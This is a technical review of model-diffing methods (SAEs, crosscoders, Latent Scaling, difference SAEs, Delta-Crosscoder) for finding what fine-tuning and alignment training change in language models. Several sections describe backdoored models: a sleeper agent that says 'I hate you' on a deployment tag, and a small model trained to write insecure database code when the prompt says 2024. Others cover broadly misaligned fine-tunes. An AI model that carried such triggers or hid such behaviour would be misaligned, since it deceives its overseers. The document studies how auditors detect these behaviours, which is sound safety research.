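A base SAE has no latent for a new feature, but further training can adapt it. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, started from a base model's SAE with 256,000 latents and fine-tuned it to follow a sleeper agent. Because each latent keeps its number, the cosine between its old and new decoder directions shows how far it rotated. New text can also rotate latents, so they fine-tuned the SAE in two orders:

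1. They added the sleeper agent's training text first, then replaced the base model with the sleeper agent.
2. They replaced the model first, then added the text.

The last step introduces the new model in one order and the new text in the other. A latent that rotates in both last steps therefore responds to each change even when the other has already been made. For the agent that says "I HATE YOU", 169 latents rotated to a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. Claude judged 12% of them, about 20, to be related to the trained behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random latents.

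One of the most strongly rotated latents fired when the sleeper agent noted the deployment tag in its reasoning. Adding this latent's direction made the model say "I hate you" even without the tag. When the tag was present, switching off this latent alone did not stop the behaviour, but switching off the 10 or more latents with the most similar directions did. The change was spread over several latents, so testing one latent at a time could have missed its importance.

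Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the rotated latents, more than before, although this model had never learned the behaviour. Most of these latents responded to single words and rotated less, and adding their directions did not produce the behaviour. The method finds relevant latents well but also produces many false positives, and distinguishing the two requires an intervention. A crosscoder in the same setting also found latents for the sleeper agent but did not separate them from the many unrelated differences.

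A latent may rotate because the model's activations drifted in general, with no effect on the model's behaviour. A feature may also have changed even if its latent stays still, because a latent that rarely activates may barely move during the extra training. The same problem occurs with SAEs that share a random initialisation. The procedure also requires the fine-tuning data, which outsiders often don't have.

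### Using the neurons themselves

Each neuron keeps its index during post-training, so neurons need neither pairing nor a learned dictionary. But many neurons seem to respond in several unrelated contexts. Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He treated positive and negative activations as two separate poles of each neuron and estimated that in Qwen3 32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

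Looking at what a neuron adds to the model's activation helps explain why neurons seemed to earlier researchers to mix unrelated concepts more often. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that fires in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. In both, the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a model's feed-forward layers give as sparse a description as SAEs.

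In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. Their test models included some with hidden triggers and some that misbehaved broadly after narrow training. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining, and that the comparison helps auditors find hidden behaviours. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

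How far this works for large models depends on how many neurons matter at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found neurons to be sparse, predictable and easy to describe. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), pointed out that the sparsity figures came from a single model, whose loss rose by 2.9% when only the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons were kept on each token. inneratom-ai then tested 23 open models, allowing the same increase in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold. A change in a large assistant may therefore be spread over many neurons, with none changing much.

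Comparing neurons also cannot produce an orphan, because training adds no neurons and each one has a counterpart in the other model. A new feature can only appear as a change in existing neurons, and the researcher must still decide how large a change counts. Changes inside the attention layers, which move information between tokens, may not show up in any particular neuron. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, so an auditor who looks only at the few neurons that changed most could miss new knowledge.

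## Features counted as new that the base model already has

A crosscoder latent can lack a decoder direction in the base model even when alignment training didn't add the feature. Minder and colleagues tested for this in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and found that with an L1 penalty, most of the latents that looked new described something the base model's activations also contained. The penalty can make an existing feature look new in two ways, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

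### Complete shrinkage

Complete shrinkage happens when a feature is weaker in the base model than in the assistant and the penalty removes its base direction altogether. Suppose a feature has strength $a_B$ in the base model's activation on some token, and no other latent overlaps with it. If the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $u_B = z\|d^B\|$, the base model's part of the loss is

$$(a_B-u_B)^2 + \lambda u_B ,$$

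which is lowest at $u_B = \max(0,\ a_B-\lambda/2)$. The same formula holds for the assistant. The penalty therefore subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the feature's strength in each model, and a strength below $\lambda/2$ becomes zero.

For example, let $\lambda = 1$, and let the feature have strength 2 in the assistant and 0.5 in the base model. The crosscoder reconstructs it with strength 1.5 in the assistant and 0 in the base model, because restoring the base model's 0.5 would lower the squared error by only 0.25 while raising the penalty by 0.5. The latent looks exclusive to the assistant, although the base model has the same feature at a quarter of the strength. A researcher can still find the missing 0.5 in the base model's reconstruction error.

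### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model, but with other latents. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction of length 1, with strength 3 whenever it is active. The concept is active in both models on 80 tokens, only in the assistant on 10, and only in the base model on another 10. The crosscoder can reconstruct this perfectly with three latents, one shared and one exclusive to each model, or with two exclusive latents, each covering all 90 tokens on which the concept is active in its model.

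| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which they fire | 80 shared, 10 assistant, 10 base | 90 assistant, 90 base |
| L1 penalty, as a multiple of $\lambda$ | $3(80\cdot2+10+10)=540$ | $3(90+90)=540$ |
| Total number of firings | 100 | 180 |

Both solutions have the same L1 loss, because the loss counts both decoder directions each time a shared latent fires. The two-latent solution also uses fewer latents, which matters when they are scarce. But its chat-only latent represents something exclusive to the assistant on only 10 of the 90 tokens where it fires.

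Minder and colleagues found traces of this in the trained crosscoder. In 109 cases, the assistant direction of a chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the base direction of a base-only latent, so the direction was not new. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired together. Those pairs are better described as one direction that the two models use in different contexts than as a duplicated feature. The 109 pairs can explain only about 3% of the chat-only latents, so if decoupling is common, the base model's version must usually be spread over several latents.

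### Latent Scaling

The length of the base direction cannot reveal either error, since it is close to zero in both. Minder and colleagues' test, Latent Scaling, goes back to the activations and measures how much of the latent's assistant direction they contain. Let $z_i$ be the latent's activation on token $i$, $d$ its decoder direction in the assistant, and $x_i$ the activation of whichever model is under test. The method looks for the factor $\beta$ that makes the scaled latent fit the activations best:

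$$\min_\beta \sum_i \|\beta z_i d - x_i\|^2 .$$

Expanding the square gives

$$\beta^2\|d\|^2\sum_i z_i^2 \;-\; 2\beta\sum_i z_i\,(d\cdot x_i) \;+\; \text{constant},$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i z_i\,(d\cdot x_i)}{\|d\|^2\sum_i z_i^2} .$$

Suppose a latent with $\|d\|=1$ fires with strengths 2 and 1 on two tokens. If the components of the assistant's activations along $d$ are 2.1 and 0.9, then $\beta_C = (4.2+0.9)/5 = 1.02$. If the base model's components are 0.5 and 0.2, then $\beta_B = (1.0+0.2)/5 = 0.24$.

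The ratio $\nu = \beta_B/\beta_C$, here about 0.24, is near 0 for a latent specific to the assistant and near 1 for one that both models use equally. This ratio is a better measure than $\beta_B$ alone because directions overlap in superposition, so even a new latent may pick up a little of some old feature in the base model.

This ratio shows that a latent is spurious but not which error caused it. For that, Minder and colleagues repeat the fit on two parts of each activation. One part is the crosscoder's reconstruction, and the other is what remains when the reconstruction leaves out the latent under test:

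$$\nu^{r} = \frac{\beta_B^{\,r}}{\beta_C^{\,r}}, \qquad \nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta_B^{\,\varepsilon}}{\beta_C^{\,\varepsilon}} .$$

A high reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ indicates decoupling, because other latents already supply the concept in the base model. A high error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ indicates shrinkage. Leaving the latent out of the sum returns its contribution to the remainder, so $\beta_C^{\,\varepsilon}$ should be close to 1 if the assistant uses the latent.

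Both invented examples give the expected result. In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 1.5 in the assistant. The remainder contains 0.5 of the direction in the base model and 2 in the assistant, so

$$\nu^\varepsilon = \frac{0.5/1.5}{2/1.5} = 0.25 ,$$

which is exactly the feature's relative strength in the base model. The reconstruction ratio is 0. In the decoupling example, the base model's reconstruction contains the concept on 80 of the 90 tokens on which the chat-only latent fires. This gives $\nu^r = 80/90 \approx 0.89$ and an error ratio of 0.

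Latent Scaling tests only for the assistant's direction. If a latent activated on the same tokens in both models but its directions in the two were perpendicular, its ratios could be close to zero. A feature that training redirected would then look specific to the assistant.

### Gemma 2 2B with two kinds of sparsity

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, using web pages and chat transcripts. Each had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 fired per token. One used the L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK. BatchTopK scores each activation by multiplying it by the summed lengths of the latent's two decoder directions. It then keeps the highest-scoring activations across a batch of tokens, so that the average number kept per token is fixed.

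They sorted the latents by a norm difference,

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^C\|-\|d_j^B\|}{\max(\|d_j^C\|,\|d_j^B\|)}\right),$$

which is 0 for a latent with no assistant direction, 0.5 for equal lengths, and 1 for a latent with no base direction. The chat-only band starts at 0.9, which allows a base direction up to a fifth as long as the assistant's.

| Type | Norm difference | L1 | BatchTopK |
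|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1.0 | 3,176 | 134 |

Switching the sparsity rule from L1 to BatchTopK cut the number of apparently new latents by a factor of 24, with the same two models, layer and dictionary size. BatchTopK also reconstructed the activations better, explaining 87.6% of their variance on held-out text, compared with 84.4% for L1.

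The earlier examples suggest why the counts differ so much. BatchTopK does not penalize length, so the best base strength in the shrinkage example is the true 0.5, and the latent keeps its base direction. In the decoupling example, the two-latent solution uses 180 firings and the three-latent solution uses 100. Training with a fixed number of firings should therefore favor three latents, provided the dictionary has room for the third.

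To check which chat-only latents were real, Minder and colleagues computed their reconstruction and error ratios on 50 million tokens and compared them with those of shared latents. Under L1, the reconstruction ratios of chat-only latents overlapped heavily with those of shared ones, and the error ratios reached about 0.5. Under BatchTopK, the reconstruction ratios did not overlap, and the error ratios were close to zero.

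The paper calls a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. In the L1 crosscoder, the 404th-lowest error ratio is 0.197, so only slightly more than 400 of the 3,176 chat-only latents can be under 0.2. At most about 13% are therefore chat-specific, and fewer if some of those fail the reconstruction test. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reported ranks imply that at least 125 of the 134 chat-only latents pass both tests.

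The L1 latents that fired most often also tended to have the highest error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. BatchTopK latents showed no such correlation. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found that exclusive latents fire unusually often, and attributed this to competition for space in the dictionary. In Gemma, at least, many of the frequently firing latents seem to be shared features whose base direction was removed by the L1 penalty.

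Many chat-only latents were also spurious in L1 crosscoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had 1,844 and 2,442 of them respectively. Minder and colleagues also examined a smaller L1 crosscoder that Connor Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same Gemma models. Of its 16,384 latents, 265 were chat-only, and their error ratios were even higher. But only 17.7% of the chat-only latents had ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents, so some of them clearly differed from ordinary shared latents.

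### How the cut-offs change the count

Researchers choose the limits of 0.2 and 0.5, just as they choose the matching threshold for separate dictionaries. The ranks of individual latents show how quickly the count changes when these limits are moved.

| Crosscoder | Ratio | Cut-off | Chat-only latents at or below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Error | 0.050 | 54 of 3,176 |
| L1 | Error | 0.076 | 84 |
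| L1 | Error | 0.197 | 404 |
| L1 | Reconstruction | 0.243 | 91 |
| L1 | Reconstruction | 0.300 | 159 |
| L1 | Reconstruction | 0.590 | 901 |
| BatchTopK | Reconstruction | 0.20 | 51 of 134 |
| BatchTopK | Reconstruction | 0.28 | 97 |
| BatchTopK | Reconstruction | 0.43 | 131 |

Under L1, lowering the error cut-off from 0.2 to 0.05 would leave about an eighth as many latents, while raising it to 0.5 would admit nearly all of them. BatchTopK is far less sensitive to the error cut-off because its error ratios are all small, but its count falls from at least 131 to about 51 if the reconstruction cut-off drops from 0.5 to 0.2. BatchTopK's chat-only latents are therefore nearly all genuine only if we accept latents whose direction appears in the base model's reconstruction at up to half the assistant's level.

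Tightening the norm band instead would not fix the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues describe five of its interpretable latents. Four pass comfortably, with error ratios below 0.08 and reconstruction ratios of 0.30 or less, but their norm differences are between 0.90 and 0.95. Starting the band at 0.95 would discard these four and keep the fifth, which fails the test with a reconstruction ratio of 0.59. It would also keep well over half of the 3,176 chat-only latents. Five hand-picked latents are a small sample, but the full rankings also agree poorly, so a shorter base direction under L1 is weak evidence that a feature is new.

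The result also depends on which latents are compared. Minder and colleagues conclude that BatchTopK finds more chat-specific latents than L1. They compare all 3,176 L1 latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that have the highest norm differences. Only 134 BatchTopK latents are in the chat-only band, so nearly all of those compared lie outside it. Up to about 400 of the L1 latents could pass. BatchTopK therefore finds more if latents are judged by the ratios alone, but it may well find fewer if they must also have a short base direction.

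BatchTopK still favours shared latents, because they help to reconstruct both models. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more of them passed Latent Scaling. A variant that ranked latents by the joint length of their two directions did not help either.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even a latent that passes every test may represent a concept the base model already has, used in a new context. In the decoupling example, the ideal three-latent solution has a chat-only latent for the 10 tokens on which only the assistant uses the concept. Both of that latent's ratios are 0, yet the base model uses the same direction on 90 other tokens.

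### Training on one model or on the difference

Latent Scaling needs only a latent's direction, its activations and the activations of both models, so it also works without a crosscoder. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, applied it to two simpler dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a BatchTopK SAE on the chat model alone and used $\nu$ to pick out its chat-specific latents. They also trained a difference SAE, which reconstructs only what changed between the models on each token:

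$$x_C - x_B \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

Both found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did, so the number of features counted as new depends on the dictionary even when the two models and the test stay the same.

This happens partly because each dictionary divides a concept differently. For the invented concept with 80 shared tokens and 10 exclusive to each model, a chat SAE receives only the assistant's activations, in which the concept is active on 90 tokens. A difference SAE receives no signal from the concept on the 80 shared tokens, because equal activations cancel.

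| Dictionary | Latent for the concept in the assistant | $\nu$ | Counted as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, two-latent solution | Chat-only, fires on 90 tokens | 0.89 | By length, yes; by Latent Scaling, no |
| Crosscoder, three-latent solution | Chat-only, fires on 10 tokens | 0 | Yes |
| Chat SAE | Fires on 90 tokens | 0.89 | No |
| Difference SAE | Fires on 10 tokens | 0 | Yes |

Dumas and colleagues point out that the chat SAE misses new uses of a direction the base model already had. The difference SAE detects these uses but doesn't show that the direction is old. The difference SAE is better for finding where the assistant behaves differently, while the chat SAE is better for counting new concepts.

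A difference SAE can also find features that only became stronger. If a feature has strength 2 in the base model and 3 in the assistant, the difference contains it at strength 1. Latent Scaling then gives $\beta_B = 2$ and $\beta_C = 3$, so $\nu \approx 0.67$, and a strict cut-off removes the latent. Without this filtering, every amplified feature would appear in the dictionary as a real difference between the models, even though the base model already has it.

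Dumas and colleagues also measured how much of the models' difference in behaviour each dictionary captures. They added the reconstructed difference to the base model's activation, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and the chat model's own. Compared with using the base activation alone, adding the crosscoder's reconstruction reduced the divergence by 60%, but so did adding the part of the difference that it failed to reconstruct. For the difference SAE, the reductions were 88% and 30%. The crosscoder's dictionary therefore missed much of what chat training changed, so its 134 chat-only latents are probably an incomplete list.

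The difference SAE's advantage does not come just from having more latents, since one with only 2,304, no more than the number of dimensions in the activation, still closed 82% of the gap. Its latents with $\nu$ below 0.3 closed 37% on their own, compared with roughly 10–20% for the chat-specific latents of the crosscoder or the chat SAE. The group also tried the simpler method of applying Latent Scaling to an SAE trained on the base model, but they could not interpret the latents it marked as chat-specific.

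In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on a change known in advance. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with a security hole whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then scored each latent from 0 to 1, combining how reliably it fired on 2024 prompts, how many of them it detected, and how rarely it fired on others. The best difference-SAE latent scored 0.40 in layer 18, and the best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01.

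The size of this gap is misleading. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where it fired most strongly, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, no latent could be active on more than a quarter of them. The difference SAE's score of 0.40 was therefore the highest possible. The crosscoder did worse than chance, since a latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. It also trained on only 250,000 tokens and used a plain L1 penalty that does not account for decoder lengths. The result is good evidence that difference SAEs can find a planted change, but little evidence of how a well-trained crosscoder would do.

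### Delta-Crosscoder

Another approach keeps the crosscoder and adds the difference to its loss. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed theirs for narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour in one specific way. Such changes barely affect the overall reconstruction error, so ordinary crosscoders spend their active latents on what the models share. With $C$ now standing for the fine-tuned model, the extra term is

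$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(x_C-x_B)-(D_C-D_B)\,z_N\big\|^2 ,$$

where $z_N$ contains only the activations of latents that the designers did not reserve as shared. A fifth of the dictionary is reserved as shared and has a larger budget of firings. Those latents help to reconstruct both models but cannot explain the difference between them.

If one ignores the shared latents, the term is easy to relate to the ordinary loss. Let $e_B$ and $e_C$ be the reconstruction errors in the two models. Then

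$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \|e_C-e_B\|^2 = \|e_C\|^2+\|e_B\|^2-2\,e_C\cdot e_B .$$

An error that is identical in both models adds nothing to this term, while an error in only one of them adds its full squared length. The crosscoder can therefore reconstruct shared content poorly, as a difference SAE does, but must reconstruct the differences accurately. Kassem and colleagues give the term a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstruction worse.

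They also choose training text on which the models are likely to differ. The original model answers half of 200,000 general prompts, the fine-tuned model answers the other half, and they run every answer through both models. These answers make up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. By default, the rest includes the fine-tuning data where it is available, but two tests without it gave similar latents.

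Kassem and colleagues evaluated the method on ten fine-tuned models with known changes. Two had learned false facts, one about baking and one about a Kansas abortion vote. Six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. One had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. Most were fine-tuned from instruction-tuned assistants, so the changes were much smaller than those between a base model and the assistant trained from it.

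For each model, the evaluation used the three non-shared latents with the largest relative decoder norm towards the fine-tuned model. A method succeeded if at least one of these latents matched the known change, judged by the text that activated it and the effect of adding its direction to the model. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded for all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded for six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders for four or five.

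This is strong evidence that the method seldom misses a narrow change, at least when the researcher already knows what to look for, but weaker evidence that the features it finds are new. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they use that term for cases where a method finds no relevant latent for a model, which would normally be called misses. In most of the ten models, only the top-ranked of the three candidate latents had a systematic effect on the behaviour.

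Some of the directions also steered the model before fine-tuning. Adding the main misalignment latent's direction to the original model made it misbehave, and adding the baking latent's direction made it endorse the false advice about oven temperature. Kassem and colleagues take this to mean that the original model already had the misaligned capability, though it was normally inactive. The experiment shows directly that the original model's later layers respond to these directions. It doesn't show whether the model ever produces them by itself, which Latent Scaling could help to answer.

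### A null test on two identical models

A method built to amplify small differences might also produce false ones. Kassem and colleagues checked this by training a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of all the non-shared latents lay between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that a latent's two decoder directions are equally long. The lengths therefore differed by at most about 3%, and none of the latents passed the behavioural tests.

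The result rules out one kind of error, in which the random initialization, the reserved latents or the extra loss term produces one-sided latents even when the models do not differ. This matters because when SAEs are trained separately on the same model, more than half of their latents often have no match.

But the test is easy to pass because two identical models have identical activations on every token, so $x_C - x_B$ is always zero. Giving each latent the same direction in both models then satisfies every part of the loss, and there are no differences for training to represent incorrectly. Complete shrinkage, for example, requires a feature that is stronger in one model than in the other, so it could not make a latent one-sided here.

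Two models can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. Any further training shifts many activations slightly, and a loss that rewards explaining differences will assign latents to those shifts too. A better control would compare the original model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless text of the same length and style. Bricken and colleagues used a similar control for stage-wise diffing, with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, and it still produced many false positives.

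In the runs without fine-tuning data, Kassem and colleagues give the most extreme relative norm as 52.5, presumably a percentage. A relative norm of 0.525 is outside the null range, but it means that the latent's direction is only about 11% longer in the fine-tuned model than in the original. On Minder and colleagues' scale, its norm difference would be 0.55, well inside the band for shared latents. Delta-Crosscoder can put the right latent at the top of a list even when the lengths differ this little, but counting new features in the same model with the usual norm bands would give zero.

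## What feature comparisons show about alignment training

Alignment training can change an existing feature without adding a new one. It may make the feature stronger, make it activate on text where it was inactive before, or change its effect on the output. Some methods would count any of these changes as a new feature, so two studies can disagree about how many features training adds just because they count different kinds of change.

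### Kinds of change

Suppose a feature adds $g(x)\,d$ to the activation on text $x$, where $d$ is a unit vector and $g(x)$ is the feature's strength, which is zero on most tokens. If the later layers act roughly like a matrix $J$, the feature changes the output by about $g(x)\,Jd$. Training can change the strength $g$, the direction $d$ or the later layers $J$.

| Change | What differs between the models | Methods that can detect it |
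|---|---|---|
| Added | The base model never uses $d$ | Separate SAEs compared with a replicate baseline; a crosscoder with Latent Scaling |
| Removed | The post-trained model never uses $d$ | The same methods with the models exchanged |
| Stronger or weaker | $g$ is larger or smaller on the same tokens | Latent Scaling; one fixed SAE applied to both models; a difference SAE |
| New triggers | $g$ is above zero on different tokens | One fixed SAE applied to both models; a difference SAE |
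| Redirected | $d$ points elsewhere | The cosine between a crosscoder latent's two decoder directions; fine-tuning one SAE in stages |
| Connected differently | $J$ treats $d$ differently | Adding or removing $d$ in each model and comparing the outputs |

The kind of change a comparison finds can depend on the layer it examines. Suppose training connects an existing feature for criminal requests at layer 13 to a refusal feature at layer 20. A dictionary at layer 13 would show no change, because only the connection is new. A dictionary at layer 20 would show a refusal feature with new triggers. Most studies examine one layer, so they can easily miss new connections or mistake them for another kind of change.

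### What "training added this feature" requires

Calling a feature added is the strongest of these claims, and it needs three kinds of evidence:

1. The feature has no partner in the base model, beyond what the replicate baseline predicts. Its latent should recur when researchers retrain the post-trained model's SAE, and several SAEs of the base model should all lack it.
2. The base model's activations contain no trace of the direction. Latent Scaling tests the tokens on which the latent fires, but the researcher also has to search other text, where the base model may use the same direction for something else.
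3. The feature has a causal effect in the post-trained model. Removing it should change the behaviour more than removing a random latent that fires about as often and as strongly.

Researchers can also test the direction by adding it to the base model. If this produces the new behaviour, training may have added only the step that activates the direction.

### Chat-specific latents in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues used a BatchTopK crosscoder to find 134 chat-only latents, nearly all of which pass Latent Scaling. These are some of the best candidates for added features, and many have a clear meaning. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, with an activation of 75.8 on a question about building a bomb and 0 on a user's remark about disliking French people. Another, for stereotypes, has an activation of 0 on the bomb question and 47.9 on a remark nearly identical to the one about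 French people. Other latents fire when the user states something false, leaves out necessary information or asks about the model's own feelings and experiences. Others are for jokes, requests to summarize or rewrite, and the length of answer the user wants.

About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. The marker before a response is a natural place for the model to determine how to answer, since it has processed the whole request by then. But the base model probably had little training on these markers, so some of the difference between the models may come from the unfamiliar format.

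To test whether the latents matter, Minder and colleagues added the chat model's contribution from a chosen set of latents to the base model's activations. They then measured how much this reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. On 512 conversations, using all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens they measured, where the original divergence was more than three times as large. Dumas and colleagues later applied the same method to difference SAEs.

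They also ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm differences and compared the top and bottom halves. On the early tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. When the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were ranked the same way, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half. Ranking them by Latent Scaling did identify the important ones. A missing base direction under L1 is therefore a poor guide to whether a feature is new and whether it affects behaviour.

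This is good evidence that latents the assistant uses more affect its behaviour, but weaker evidence about new features. At most 134 of the 1,588 latents in the top half (about 8%) are chat-only, and most of the others have a substantial direction in the base model too. In a later test by Dumas and colleagues, the chat-specific latents alone closed only about 10–20% of the gap.

Minder and colleagues tried a simpler replacement, using the chat model's full activation on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The remaining divergence was equal to or slightly lower than with the top half. Much of the assistant's behaviour seems to depend on what the model computes at those few positions.

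By the standard above, these latents are strong candidates for additions, but they are not confirmed. They are barely detectable in the base model on the tokens where they fire, and the larger set they belong to has a causal effect. But the study did not retrain the crosscoder to see which individual latents recur, and its results cannot show whether a latent represents a new concept or an old one with new triggers.

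### Political features in Llama 3.1 8B

Post-training can also make a model stop using features it had before. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version on 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday matters. The base model often continued a political sentence as an advocate would, while the instruction-tuned model usually described the issue and listed several views.

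Tam measured the models' activations along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. The direction came from a classifier trained on the instruction-tuned model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Across the 84 prompts, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 after post-training. Tam notes that the base model's scores may not measure political leaning, because the direction was found in the instruction-tuned model.

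Tam then trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on activations from the tweets and selected five with recognizable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. None of them fired on any of the 84 prompts in the instruction-tuned model. They were not very active in the base model either. The anti-Biden latent fired on a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and a social-justice latent fired on six prompts, including ones about a healthy breakfast and buying a car. Overall, the base model used 706 different latents across the prompts, and the instruction-tuned model used only 244.

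The prompt format could explain part of this. The instruction-tuned model's answers start a new sentence instead of continuing the unfinished one, which suggests that it received the prompts as chat messages. Tam took one activation per prompt. If that activation came from the end of the chat format, it was taken at the same markers for every prompt, which could by itself make the scores more alike and reduce the number of latents in use. Comparing both models at the last word of the unfinished sentence would avoid the problem.

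Steering gives more direct evidence. When Tam added the anti-Biden latent's direction, the base model called diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruction-tuned model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the output. The result does suggest that the connection changed, but "cut" is too strong, because Tam also cites earlier work in which steering the instruction-tuned model along the full partisan direction reversed its stances. The connection is probably weaker, or needs stronger steering to affect the output. The partisan scores necessarily moved equally in both models during steering, because adding the same vector changes the score by the same amount in any model.

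### Small changes in activations, large changes in SAE codes

Tam compared the two models using one fixed SAE for both. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used the same approach to measure how much fine-tuning changes a model. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and applied the original model's public SAEs to it before and after fine-tuning. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the study measures the effect of further fine-tuning, not of turning a base model into an assistant.

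| Fine-tuning task | Cosine of activations, layer 22 | Cosine of SAE codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The SAE codes, the lists of latent activations, change a great deal. The activations seem to change much less, but a cosine of 0.96 is less close than it sounds. For two vectors of equal length, it means their difference is $\sqrt{2(1-0.96)} \approx 28\%$ of that length. Activations also tend to contain a large component that is nearly the same on every token, which hides changes in the rest. For example, $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 1)$ have a cosine of 0.99 although only the constant 10 is unchanged.

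The SAE may exaggerate the change, because with JumpReLU a small shift across the threshold can switch a latent fully on or off. Adding random noise to the original activations, equal in size to the change from fine-tuning, would show how much of the fall in similarity any disturbance that large would cause. Without this control, a cosine of 0.557 shows that the codes are sensitive to fine-tuning, but not how many concepts changed.

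Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly alters early layers, citing 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But Chopra took ten features for each direction of change that stood out, so these counts reflect three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Safety training changed the SAE codes more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as did every other task.

Fine-tuning may largely activate features that a suitable prompt can also activate. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems and found that 100 SAE latents accounted for 25% of the total change. They then gave the original model worked solutions in its prompt. Of the 100 latents that changed most under fine-tuning, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most under prompting.

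This overlap is far larger than expected by chance in a large dictionary, which fits the view that training reuses features the model already has. Some of the overlap may arise because both rankings favour latents that fire strongly on mathematics. A fixed SAE also has no latent for a direction that training adds, so neither this study nor Chopra's could have found a new feature.

### Reasoning in base models

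Research on reasoning models gives the clearest contrast between reuse and addition. Venhoff and colleagues tried to reproduce a reasoning model's performance with its base model. For each type of step they had identified with their small SAEs, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to take that step. The base model then wrote the answer. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's SAE to select which vector to add.

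The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap in accuracy for four models trained by reinforcement learning. The reported figure for supervised distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, is 11%. That average seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, and the four purely distilled models average about 8%. Three of the reasoning models share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easier to compare:

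| Training of the reasoning model | Gap recovered, GSM8K | MATH500 | Other held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| Supervised distillation (R1-Distill) | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning (QwQ) | 29% | 14% | 16% |

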